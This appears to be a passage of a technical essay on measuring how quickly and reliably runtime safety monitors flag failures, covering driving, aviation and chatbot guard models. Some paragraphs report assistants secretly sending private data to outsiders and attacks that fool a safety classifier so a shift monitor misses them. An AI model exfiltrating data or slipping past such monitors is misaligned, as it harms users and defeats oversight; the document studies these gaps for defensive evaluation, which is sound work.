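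Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless conversations. The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, but only 38.8% on average across the seven new kinds. Adding two out-of-distribution scores raised that average to 45.7%. One was the Mahalanobis distance, and the other measured how improbable the text was under a language model trained on safe conversations.

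These averages give each kind of failure the same weight. If every conversation counts equally, recall falls to about 30% for the guard model and about 36% for the combination, because the largest groups include some of the hardest to detect. The combination caught 89.7% of the conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, but only 0.6% of those in which the assistant wrote insecure code.

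The harmless conversations also have to resemble real use. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but it flagged 98.4% once the Mahalanobis distance was added. This is easy to fix once developers know that Swahili is the problem. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data for the distance score cut the rate to 7.6%, with no loss of recall.

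Feng and colleagues suggest that a flag could block the reply or send the conversation to the developer for review. Recall equals C(T) if the failure is in the final reply and the system holds that reply until the monitor finishes. For other cases, their results do not give C(T), because they score each conversation as a whole. In one group of conversations, for example, an assistant secretly sends private data to outsiders, and a monitor that runs only at the end raises its flag after the data has been sent.

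Other monitors track a stream of requests rather than a single conversation. Many services use a safety classifier to score how harmful each request to a language model is. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that looks for changes in these scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The delay is the number of requests that arrive between the change and the alarm.

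Leong ran 800 streams with four classifiers. Each stream began with 500 harmless requests, followed by 300 altered ones, mostly harmful requests in an unusual form such as a paraphrase or a mixture of languages. The monitor raised an alarm in every stream, but in 68 the alarm came before the change. If an early alarm counts as a miss, coverage within 300 requests is 732 of 800, or 91.5%. Among the streams with no early alarm, coverage is 100%. Leong reports 86.8%, because that figure also excludes streams whose matching harmless stream set off an alarm.

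With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was about 40 requests. Leong has published the raw results, so other researchers could compute C(T) for shorter deadlines. The delays above are for an abrupt and complete change. In a simulation where only 12% of the requests were harmful, the same method detected 55% of the changes after about 1,400 requests, while CUSUM detected all of them after about 88.

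This benchmark would fail the clock test, because a monitor that always raised an alarm at request 501 would score perfectly. The change always comes after 500 requests, and the harmless streams end at 500. Leong's monitor has no access to its position in the stream, so it cannot exploit this, but a monitor trained on such streams could exploit the fixed timing.

The false alarm rates come from short streams, which makes them look low. Depending on the classifier, the monitor raised an alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless streams. It stayed off while its windows filled, so it checked only 100 or 300 requests in each stream. That is roughly one false alarm per 3,600 requests, or about 280 a day for a service that handles a million requests a day. For one classifier, the share of harmless streams with an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the traffic came from a wider mix of sources.

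An alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier has failed. If harmful requests begin to arrive and the classifier correctly gives them high scores, the score distribution changes and the monitor raises an alarm. If an attack tricks the classifier into giving harmful requests the same low scores as harmless ones, the distribution hardly changes. Leong tried this with 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Twenty-two attacks would be hard to notice in a window of 100 or more, and four of them were cut short before the classifier saw them, but the monitor clearly tends to miss attacks that fool the classifier. For this use, coverage should count the attacks that get past the classifier.

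### What each study leaves unmeasured

| Study | Test cases | Delay | C(T) | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 2,693 photographs | None | Not obtainable | Behaviour on video, false alarms per hour |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 175 car episodes and a much larger aircraft set, simulated | Forecasts three seconds ahead | Not obtainable from the forecast errors | How quickly people respond to the warnings |
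| Khalili and colleagues | 679 events in 1,440 hours of video | Mean of 3.0 images | At least 1 − 3/T, with T in images | Spread of the delays, deadline for a reaction |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | 262 failures in 1,562 simulated attempts | Mean alarm at step 133 for one monitor, often after the deadline | Roughly 10% at most for one robot that carries on | Failures that cause harm, other ways to recover |
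| Feng and colleagues | 10,235 unsafe conversations | None | Equal to recall if the system holds back the reply that contains the failure | The point at which a failure becomes detectable |
| Leong | 800 streams of requests | Mean of about 40 requests | 91.5% within 300 requests | Whether the classifier's accuracy has dropped |

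## How does coverage change the risk of the whole system?

A timely flag lowers the risk only if the model would otherwise have failed and the reaction to the flag works. The rate of dangerous events therefore depends on four quantities:

dangerous events per hour = h × p × (1 − C × s)

Here h is the number of hazard episodes per hour, p is the probability that the model fails in an episode, C is the coverage C(T), and s is the probability that the reaction succeeds after a timely flag. The model fails in an episode if acting on its output would put someone in danger.

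Suppose a car meets one hazard per 1,000 hours and its model fails on 20% of these hazards. Without a monitor, that makes 20 dangerous events per 100,000 hours. If a monitor has a coverage of 0.9 and the reaction it triggers succeeds 95% of the time, together they prevent 85.5% of these events (0.9 × 0.95), leaving about 2.9 per 100,000 hours.

Even a perfect monitor would leave 1 event per 100,000 hours, because 5% of the reactions fail. Raising the coverage to 0.95 would cut the rate to 1.95 events per 100,000 hours, while making every reaction succeed instead would cut it to 2.0, so better brakes could reduce the risk about as much as a better monitor. In Zhou and colleagues' artificial pancreas, the reaction was clearly the weaker part.

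The equation leaves out the harm from false alarms. If the monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of the resulting needless reactions causes a dangerous event, false alarms add one dangerous event per 100,000 hours, about a third of the remaining rate.

It also leaves out accidents that happen even though the model recognised the hazard. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues included these in a calculation for motorway driving in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022). They used drone recordings of German motorways and counted a hazard whenever two vehicles could be less than five seconds from a collision if the front one braked and the rear one sped up. By this definition, a new hazard begins about every 18 seconds, so a car meets about 1.8 million in 9,100 hours.

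If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, and roughly one overlooked hazard in 10,000 leads to an accident, the probability of an accident in those 9,100 hours is almost 2%. If one correctly recognised hazard in a million also leads to an accident, the probability exceeds 80%. Popov and colleagues had to assume these per-hazard accident probabilities because they had no suitable data. They also found that how long the car overlooked a hazard made no visible difference. But in their model, late recognition carries the same chance of an accident however long the delay, so this result is not evidence that delay is harmless.

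The definition of a hazard also changes what a coverage figure means. If a hazard occurs every 18 seconds, a detector that misses only one in 10,000 still misses one about every 50 hours. Evaluators therefore have to use the same definition of a hazard for h, p and C.

### Coverage on the model's failures

The most serious mistake in such calculations is to use the coverage for all episodes. The monitor can prevent harm only in the episodes where the model fails, so C has to be the coverage on those. The two figures can differ widely, as in this invented corpus of 1,000 episodes:

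| | Flagged in time | Not flagged in time | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Model copes | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| All episodes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The monitor covers 90% of all episodes but only 60% of those where the model fails. Using a coverage of 0.6 in the equation gives 8.6 remaining dangerous events per 100,000 hours, about three times as many as using 0.9.

Overall coverage alone does not show how many of the model's failures the monitor flagged. With 900 of 1,000 episodes flagged and 200 model failures, the monitor may have flagged anywhere from 100 to all 200 of the failures. The remaining rate could be anywhere from 1 to 10.5 in 100,000 hours. If the model had failed in only 100 episodes, the monitor could have missed all of them and still had 90% coverage.

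Evaluators can avoid the mistake by running the model on the corpus and counting only the episodes where it fails, but this leaves them with less data. If the model fails in 80 of 400 independent episodes, detecting all 80 shows with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 96.3%, compared with 99.3% if all 400 were counted and detected.

### Why the model and the monitor fail together

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, analysed systems in which a checker looks for errors in a main program's output. They showed that the checker and the main program do not fail independently, a problem engineers already knew affected versions of a program written by separate teams. Engineers had worried less about checkers, which are usually simpler than the main program and do a different job, and so might be expected to make different mistakes.

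They give each input a difficulty, the probability that a main program drawn at random from all those the developers might have produced would fail on it. The checker's coverage also varies from input to input. Averaged over all inputs,

P(undetected failure) = average difficulty × (1 − average coverage) − covariance of difficulty and coverage

If the checker does worse on the inputs that are hard for the main program, the covariance is negative and the rate of undetected failures is higher than the product of the two averages.

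Suppose three quarters of a car's hazards occur by day, when the model fails in 10% of them and the monitor flags 95% of those failures in time. The rest occur at night, when the model fails in 50% and the monitor flags half of those failures in time. The average difficulty is 20% and the average coverage is 83.75%, so multiplying 20% by the remaining 16.25% gives an estimate of undetected failures in 3.25% of hazards. The true figure is 6.6%, about twice as high, and almost all of these failures occur at night.

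The stratified estimate can cause this error because it weights each class by its share of hazards. For the risk equation, each class should be weighted by its share of the model's failures. In the example, night has 25% of the hazards but 62.5% of the failures, so the coverage to use in the risk equation is 66.9%.

The covariance can also be positive. Thick fog might cause the model to fail but look so unfamiliar that the monitor always flags it, in which case the product would overstate the risk. Since evaluators usually don't know the sign of the covariance, they cannot treat the product as either an upper or a lower limit.

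A monitor can fail at the same time as the neural network it checks. They often use the same camera, so glare can degrade the input to both. Many monitors also rely on the network's internal features, which may not distinguish a mattress from a road marking.

### Why coverage may not carry over to another model

Popov and Strigini argue that a checker's coverage depends on the main program, which determines the errors the checker has to catch. They illustrate their analysis with a program that calculates sines. Suppose its checker raises an alarm only if the result is above 1, which no sine can be. The checker catches the error if a fault makes the program return 1.3 instead of 0.84, but not if another fault makes it return 0.6, so its coverage is 100% with the first faulty program and zero with the second.

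Retraining a network can reduce its monitor's coverage enough to make the whole system less safe, even if the network itself fails less often. Suppose the old network fails in 200 of 1,000 episodes and the monitor flags 180 of those failures, which leaves 20 undetected. The new network fails in only 100 episodes, but the monitor flags just 60 of them, which leaves 40 undetected. The car is now more dangerous because undetected failures have doubled. Popov and Strigini describe a bug fix that has this effect by removing failures the checker would have caught and adding one it misses. Developers therefore have to measure coverage again after every change to the model.

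Coverage measured in testing can hold in service when there is good reason to expect the same mix of failures. If testers expose a computer to the same kind of radiation it will meet in service, but stronger, faults occur more often but should be of the same types. The measured coverage should then hold, unless a second fault occurs before the system has dealt with the first. Popov and Strigini see no comparable argument for software faults that testers insert, because these may be nothing like the program's real faults. The same doubt applies to artificial noise and blur in a hazard corpus.

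Other safety calculations depend on components failing independently. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, examined a design for driverless freight trains. Each module has two channels, for example one using a neural network and one using conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. With three modules and an additional voter, they calculate a hazard rate of less than one per ten million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h, even if the train has only cameras.

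This result requires the channels to fail independently, which Gleirscher and colleagues propose to check with a statistical test. Suppose each of two channels misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss one obstacle in 10,000. If the second channel misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first one misses, both miss one in 1,000. Confirming the one-in-10,000 rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 obstacles without a joint miss. Fog that blinds one camera is also likely to blind the one beside it, and for such cases the design relies on the sensors to detect that they are no longer working properly.

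### A calculation for stop signs

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a monitor can relax the requirements on a model. In its invented example, a network recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that the network misses a sign without a warning must be at most 0.2%, and the developers must show this with 99.99% confidence. If they rely on testing alone, the network must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images with stop signs.

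The car might also leave Germany, or the signs might get a new design. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network fails on all such inputs. They then subtract the failures that a monitor detects:

P(miss without warning) ≤ m × (1 − o − d) + o

Here m is the upper confidence limit on the miss rate in tests, o is the probability of use outside the intended conditions, and d is the lower confidence limit on the share of misses that the monitor detects. The value of o is set at 0.05%. In the example, the monitor detects 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but d is only about 30% because there are few misses and the confidence level is high.

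The table shows the highest m that still meets the target as each part of the argument is added. The last column assumes that one label in 1,000 is wrong and that each wrong label hides a miss.

| Included in the argument | Correct labels | One wrong label in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor for misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
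| GPS check for leaving Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The monitor raises the permitted miss rate from 0.15% to 0.21%, but the wrong labels lower it by more than that. The network in the example would still fail, because with 200 misses in 100,000 images, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.26%, which is above every value in the table.

Kläs and colleagues use the right kind of coverage because they measure detection of the network's own failures. But they count single images and set no deadline, so d would have to be measured over whole approaches to a sign before it could be used as C(T).

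They also advise against including a general OOD detector in the calculation. Developers can measure its false alarm rate on ordinary data, but not its detection rate, because they have no representative sample of inputs from outside the intended conditions. They should still use such a detector as a last line of defence. The calculation can include the GPS check because developers can estimate how often cars leave the country and how reliably GPS detects this.

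### An event tree with an estimated shift rate

Kläs and colleagues estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs before the system enters service. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate it while the system runs. They use an event tree, a diagram from nuclear and aerospace engineering that branches at each event and gives every branch a probability. The tree branches first on whether the input has shifted away from the training data, then on whether the detector flags it, and finally on whether the network is right. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

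The detector supplies the probability for the first branch, but its raw flags include false positives and leave out missed shifts. The corrected estimate is

shift rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of shifted images and 10% of ordinary ones. If it flags 26% of the latest images, an estimated 20% of them are shifted. On NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by setting, a network correctly classified 93% of validation images from its training setting and about 25% of images from other settings. If 20% of its images came from other settings, its expected accuracy would be about 79%.

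Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams from five datasets. The estimated accuracy was typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true value. When shifts were frequent, the estimate was often at least ten times closer to the true value than the accuracy measured on ordinary validation data. When shifts were rare, it was usually no better. In most of the streams, each batch was either entirely shifted or entirely ordinary, and the errors were much larger when batches mixed the two.

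The tree can account for failures that coincide because it uses separate values for the network's accuracy on flagged and unflagged inputs. But all of these values come from shifts that the developers already have data on. If the detector in the example flags only 50% of images with a new kind of shift, it will flag 18% of all images. The estimated shift rate will then be 10% instead of 20%, and it will fall further as coverage gets worse, which makes the system appear safer.

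Risk can be calculated from the tree by assigning a cost to each outcome. In the study's example, a network marks polyps in images from bowel examinations. An examination costs $635, and a missed polyp adds $6,100 in later treatment. If a clinician reviews every case, the average cost is about $1,925. The network alone is therefore worth using only if it fails in fewer than about 21% of cases. The network alone became more expensive than full manual review at a shift rate of about 0.4. With a detector that triggered review by a clinician, the system became more expensive only at a shift rate of about 0.9.

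The best detector for these images was right only 75% of the time, averaged over shifted and ordinary images. It was still worth using because a needless review costs about $1,300 and a missed polyp costs more than four times as much. In this example, improving the detector's accuracy reduced the risk more than improving the network's accuracy by the same amount. The costs are only illustrative, and a needless emergency stop on a motorway could be far more expensive relative to a miss.

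### A fallback that is always ready

These calculations assume that the reaction succeeds. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, design the controller to ensure this in advance. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

The designers first define a recovery set, the states in which the vehicle stays safe without its neural network. For a drone, one such state could be sitting in a field after landing. At every step the controller makes a normal plan, which uses the network's estimates, and a fallback plan, which uses only measurements that remain reliable and must end in the recovery set. Both plans begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle can continue with the fallback plan it already has.

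In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down, and it crossed only when it had a fallback plan that reached the far side. Another controller, which looked for a landing place only after the alarm, landed the drone on the road.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays within its safety limits if a safe plan exists at the start and the network's error stays within a chosen bound until the alarm. In the risk equation, this means s is 1. But if the episode begins when the error first exceeds the bound, the required time is zero, so the alarm must come at that step or earlier.

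No monitor can be certain to do this, so they also limit the probability that it fails. They record runs in which the error exceeds the bound, note the monitor's score at that moment, and use these scores to decide when to raise an alarm. If such an error occurs in service, the probability that the alarm does not come in time is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where δ is a tolerance that the developers choose, n is the number of recorded errors, and D measures how much the errors in service differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. D is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the developers record the runs with the same controller, using the true error to trigger the fallback. Even then, a small miss probability requires many recorded errors. Guaranteeing 10% takes at least 10, and guaranteeing 0.02%, the miss rate that Pai allows for runway signs, takes at least 5,000.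 With fewer, the monitor would have to raise an alarm every time.

One test of the method used a flight simulator, in which an aircraft had to stay on the runway while taxiing. The aircraft's network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the aircraft also met other conditions, such as rain and snow. After calibration on 100 runs, the miss rate in 900 test runs stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. There were almost no false alarms at limits of 5% or higher. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

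The calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. In conditions missing from the calibration runs, D could be as high as 1, and the guarantee would then be empty.

### What the standards ask for

Neither ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, nor the 2024 machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a coverage target for a monitor. Under ISO 21448, developers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so they have to derive a coverage target from a risk calculation. EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions for which they have shown that the system performs. Aviation's numerical limits apply to failures of a function, and developers have to work out what those limits mean for each component, as Pai did.

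ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies parts of it to a network that detects road signs. Developers must take measures to reduce the risk from the AI system's errors and argue that these measures are effective. They must also specify requirements that support safety in operation and report any conditions in which the system does not meet its requirements. None of the requirements listed in the paper sets a coverage target, though the list is not the whole standard.

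The numbers in Hawkins's example come from an analysis of the vehicle that starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and ends with a requirement to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. As with the runway signs, this per-image rate does not determine how many signs the car misses altogether. The example also allows the detector to report a stop sign in up to 1% of images without one. At ten images a second, that is up to one false detection every ten seconds on average, so the rest of the system has to filter out nearly all of them before the car brakes.

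## What does coverage of known hazards say about unknown ones?

A coverage figure describes how a monitor performed on the hazards in a corpus. To apply it to everything a car will meet on the road, developers have to rely on four premises:

1. The corpus lists the hazards that matter.
2. Its episodes resemble real ones.
3. The weights match how often each class occurs in use.
4. The monitor treats unlisted hazards like listed ones.

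If the episodes are realistic and the weights are right, the figure holds for the listed classes. Whether it holds for all hazards depends on how many are missing from the list and how well the monitor handles those:

C = (1 − u) × C_listed + u × C_unlisted

Here u is the share of future episodes that belong to unlisted classes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy the same way, into one part for situations with enough data and another for situations without. With 98% coverage on the listed classes and a u of 3%, overall coverage ranges from about 95% if the monitor misses every unlisted hazard to just over 98% if it catches them all.

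### Estimating the share of unseen hazards

The Good–Turing method can estimate u from the corpus itself. I. J. Good published it in 1953 for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species.

Suppose a fleet meets 400 hazards at random, and 12 of them, such as a loose horse, are the only one of their class. If an evaluator removes the horse, the other 399 episodes contain no horses, so it would have been new to anyone who had seen only those. The same is true of the other 11 but not of the remaining 388. An episode was therefore new relative to all the others in 12 of 400 cases, and about 3% of future episodes should be new too:

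u ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of classes with exactly one episode (singletons) and n is the number of episodes. This 3% must consist of many rare classes. A class that accounted for 0.75% of hazards would have had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 400 episodes.

Developers don't need this correction if the 400 episodes are a random sample that they didn't use to build the monitor. The unweighted share flagged in time then already accounts for rare classes, because the sample contains them in about the right proportion. The correction matters when developers have tuned the monitor on the listed classes, or when their weights for those classes add up to 100% and leave no weight for other hazards. The earlier stratified estimate for debris, animals and fog was 65%. If 3% of hazards belong to none of these classes and the monitor misses them all, the estimate drops to 63%.

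An estimate based on 12 singletons also needs a confidence limit. Developers can get one by collecting new episodes, but they must fix the number of episodes in advance and leave the list unchanged until the test is over. If 9 of 300 new episodes belong to unlisted classes, the exact binomial upper limit for u is 5.2%, and overall coverage could be as low as 93%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) avoids both restrictions with a method based on betting. A gambler could bet that u is below 3%, risking about half of his capital on each episode. An episode from a known class multiplies his capital by 1.015 (1 + 0.5 × 0.03), and an episode from a new class multiplies it by 0.515 (1 − 0.5 × 0.97). As long as u is 3% or more, he cannot expect to gain, and the probability that his capital ever reaches 20 times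 the initial amount is at most 5%. If it reaches that level, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that u has fallen below 3%. To get there, he would need 202 episodes in a row without a new class, and each new class would cancel the gains from about 45 episodes.

New classes appear often early in testing and would ruin a gambler who started betting immediately. Li and colleagues therefore average over many starting times and bet sizes. Their limit stays valid even if testers check it after every episode and stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

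They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The share of sessions with a new kind of failure fell slowly, from about 15% to below 10%. Confirming that it was below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. These percentages are of all sessions, including those without a failure, whereas a hazard corpus contains only hazards. For example, if 15% of sessions contain a failure and 9% contain a new kind, then 60% of the sessions with failures contain a new kind.

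### When the estimate fails

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the episodes are a random sample from real use, but most hazard corpora are not. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) recommends looking for test data on which the model performs badly. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the number of singletons then depends on what the testers looked for.

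Li and colleagues' method can correct for a non-random sample if we know how much more or less often each kind of input occurs in the tests than in use. Nobody knows this ratio for videos that someone picked because they looked unusual. If a hazard had no chance of entering the corpus because nobody thought of staging it, reweighting the tests cannot make up for its absence.

Episodes from the same drive cause another error. If a car passes ten loose horses in one morning, horses are not a singleton, but they would still be missing from the list without that drive. Evaluators can reduce this error by counting the classes that appear in only one drive. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, checked the estimate on text, where neighbouring words also depend on one another. The predicted rate at which a word in new text would follow its context for the first time was between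 86% and 94% of the measured rate. With an error of that size, an estimate of 3% would correspond to a true value of at most 3.5%.

The choice of classes can matter far more. u would be zero if every episode belonged to a single class called "hazard", and 100% if each episode were its own class. Pal and colleagues illustrate this with 1,533 five-second recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 classes. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78, so each class had fewer recordings on average.

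Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of the probability lies in classes with fewer than five examples, both for finely divided sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions. They used each class's observed frequency as its probability, which gives every unseen class a probability of zero, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of u.

Narrow classes raise u, but they also make it more plausible that the monitor handles unlisted hazards much as it handles listed ones. If the corpus has no ladder in the left lane at night, results for other ladders are still a fair guide, whereas a corpus without animals gives little basis for predicting how the monitor will handle one. Li and colleagues suggest counting an AI system's failure as new if existing fixes would not prevent it. Evaluators could similarly count an episode as new if results for the listed classes give no reason to expect the monitor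 to flag it.

The estimate also doesn't account for harm, so a 3% share of plastic bags counts the same as a 3% share of collapsed bridges. It applies only while the mix of hazards stays the same, and a new type of delivery robot could appear on the pavements the year after the test. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, questions the practice of arguing that a system is safe "in a given operating environment", because real environments change and nobody has defined them completely.

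### A long tail of rare hazards

Philip Koopman, a professor who works on autonomous vehicle safety, has argued that there may be too many rare hazards to find by testing. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

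Testers would count about 1,000 surprises in either case, but the Good–Turing estimates of u would differ. With 100 kinds, there would be almost no singletons, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be singletons, so the estimate would be about 99%.

Real hazards may be a mixture of common classes and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose the tail makes up 3% of episodes and is so long that no class in it ever appears twice. A corpus of 400 episodes would then have about 12 singletons, and a corpus of 4,000 would have about 120, so u would stay at about 3% however many episodes the developers collected. Without such a tail, u would fall as the corpus grew, so developers can check for a tail by recalculating u after 100, 200 and 400 episodes.

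Koopman's arithmetic shows what would happen if road hazards had a heavy tail, but it doesn't show that they have one, and the slides put a question mark after the phrase. The blog entry *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to rely on just driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. It recommends using road data to think up more classes of unusual situations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman also puts some hope in remote assistance, where a person helps the car from a distance.

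### Simulated episodes and uncertain weights

Developers often have to simulate rare and dangerous situations. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the difference between simulated and real data as one of three causes of a mismatch between training and use.

For an OOD monitor, this difference can make a test too easy, because a simulated road may look unfamiliar even when it is empty. In the BROAD benchmark, detectors could partly distinguish computer-generated pictures of familiar objects from photographs. A monitor might therefore flag a simulated mattress because of how the scene was rendered, and the evaluator would count the flag as a detection.

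Evaluators can check for this by simulating the same drives without the hazard. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of simulated mattresses in time, but also raises a flag during the same seconds in 60% of the drives without a mattress. If the simulated scenery sets off the monitor equally often in both cases, independently of the mattress, the monitor reacts to the mattress itself in

(95% − 60%) / (100% − 60%) = 87.5%

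of the episodes. Simulation can also make detection easier by leaving out dirt on the lens or glare. To measure the combined effect, developers could stage some of the simulated hazards on a track and compare the results pair by pair.

The weights are uncertain even when every episode is real. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can perfectly describe how often each input occurs in a domain as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. The uncertainty is greatest for rare hazards. If a class appears once in 400 random episodes, the 90% interval for its true share runs from 0.013% to 1.2%, almost a hundredfold range.

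### Why no detector works for every unknown

Developers cannot prove in general that a monitor will flag unlisted hazards. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) showed that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD inputs are relevant.

The reason is that, for any monitor, a source could produce only the images that the monitor rates as most familiar. These images count as OOD because the source differs from the training distribution, but the monitor rates them as more familiar than typical training images, so its AUROC on them is below 50%. Any guarantee therefore has to be limited to specified hazards. Real monitors can still be useful, because most sources of this kind are unlike anything a car would meet.

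Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, and the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), examine which assumptions would be enough. They call OOD detection learnable if some training method satisfies

average of [R(A(S)) − R_best] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here S is a sample of n ordinary inputs, A(S) is the detector the method produces from S, and R is the detector's expected loss on a mix of ordinary and OOD inputs. R_best is the lowest loss any detector of the same type could achieve. The same limit ε(n) must hold for every combination of ordinary and OOD data under consideration.

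If every combination is possible, OOD detection is not learnable, partly because ordinary and OOD inputs can overlap. For example, a grey patch in a blurred image could be either worn asphalt or a mattress. The best decision depends on how common each is, and training data without mattresses contain no information about that.

Learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs can be impossible even when they do not overlap with in-distribution inputs. For detectors that use fully connected neural networks, a standard design, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping combinations of the two only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images with one million pixels has more than seven million digits, so no developer could collect a sample that comes close to covering them.

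The results are more encouraging when the range of possible data is narrower. For instance, OOD detection is learnable for images when unfamiliar images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. A cartoon among road photographs meets this condition, but a mattress photographed on an ordinary road by the car's own camera does not, because the image differs in content but hardly in style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need to design different algorithms for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

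In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) allow the amount of data needed to differ from case to case, rather than requiring one limit for all cases. They show that several of the negative results then become positive, and they also give algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. But the result is harder for developers to use, because they cannot tell in advance how much data an unlisted hazard would require.

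The National Academies give a more practical reason for missed novelties. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, as did the network that could not tell dogs from cats. Developers try to avoid this by making the training data as diverse as possible, but they have no guarantee that the data vary in every way that matters.

### Holding out whole classes

Developers have to test how a monitor handles unlisted hazards, since theory cannot settle it. They can remove a whole class of hazards, such as animals in the German guideline's example, from all the data they use for training the monitor, setting its threshold and choosing between versions. They then measure coverage on the removed class and repeat this for every other class.

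In published tests of this kind, detection often drops sharply. Feng and colleagues' guard model, for instance, caught a far smaller share of the held-out kinds of failure than of the kind it was trained on, and Dang and colleagues' thresholds worked worse against threats missing from the tuning data. An early benchmark, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018), found that detectors' performance fell close to chance as the test images became larger and more realistic. None of these tests set a deadline, so at best they apply to the ceiling of the C(T) curve.

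The number of held-out classes limits what such a test can show, however many episodes each class contains. Suppose a monitor reaches its coverage target on all 12 held-out classes. By the exact binomial limit, it might still reach the target on only 78% of the classes that might turn up. Even this limit assumes that the 12 are a random sample of those classes. In practice, they are classes that someone knew about, which may be easier to detect than hazards nobody has noticed.

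The singletons in a random sample are the best available substitute for unseen classes because, as in Good–Turing estimation, each one shows what an episode from a new class is like. If the developers have not used any of the 12 singletons and the monitor flags 5 of them in time, the estimate of C_unlisted is 42%. With 98% coverage of the listed classes and a u of 3%, overall coverage would be about 96%. With only 12 episodes, though, C_unlisted could plausibly be as low as 18%.

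### When the test inputs are not really new

Held-out tests and OOD benchmarks can also contain inputs that are familiar to the model. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 "unfamiliar" images show ordinary cars. A perfect monitor would flag the other 900 and accept the cars, so it would score 90%. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that flags 95% of the benchmark's images, so the monitor would have to flag 50 of the cars as well. A threshold low enough for that would also flag about half of all ordinary images, giving a perfect monitor an FPR95 of about 50%.

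Wrong labels also affect the estimate of u. If an annotator records one of 50 ladders as a "metal frame", the corpus gains a false singleton, and u rises by a quarter of a percentage point in a corpus of 400. If the annotator files a rare object under a common class, the corpus loses a real singleton and u falls.

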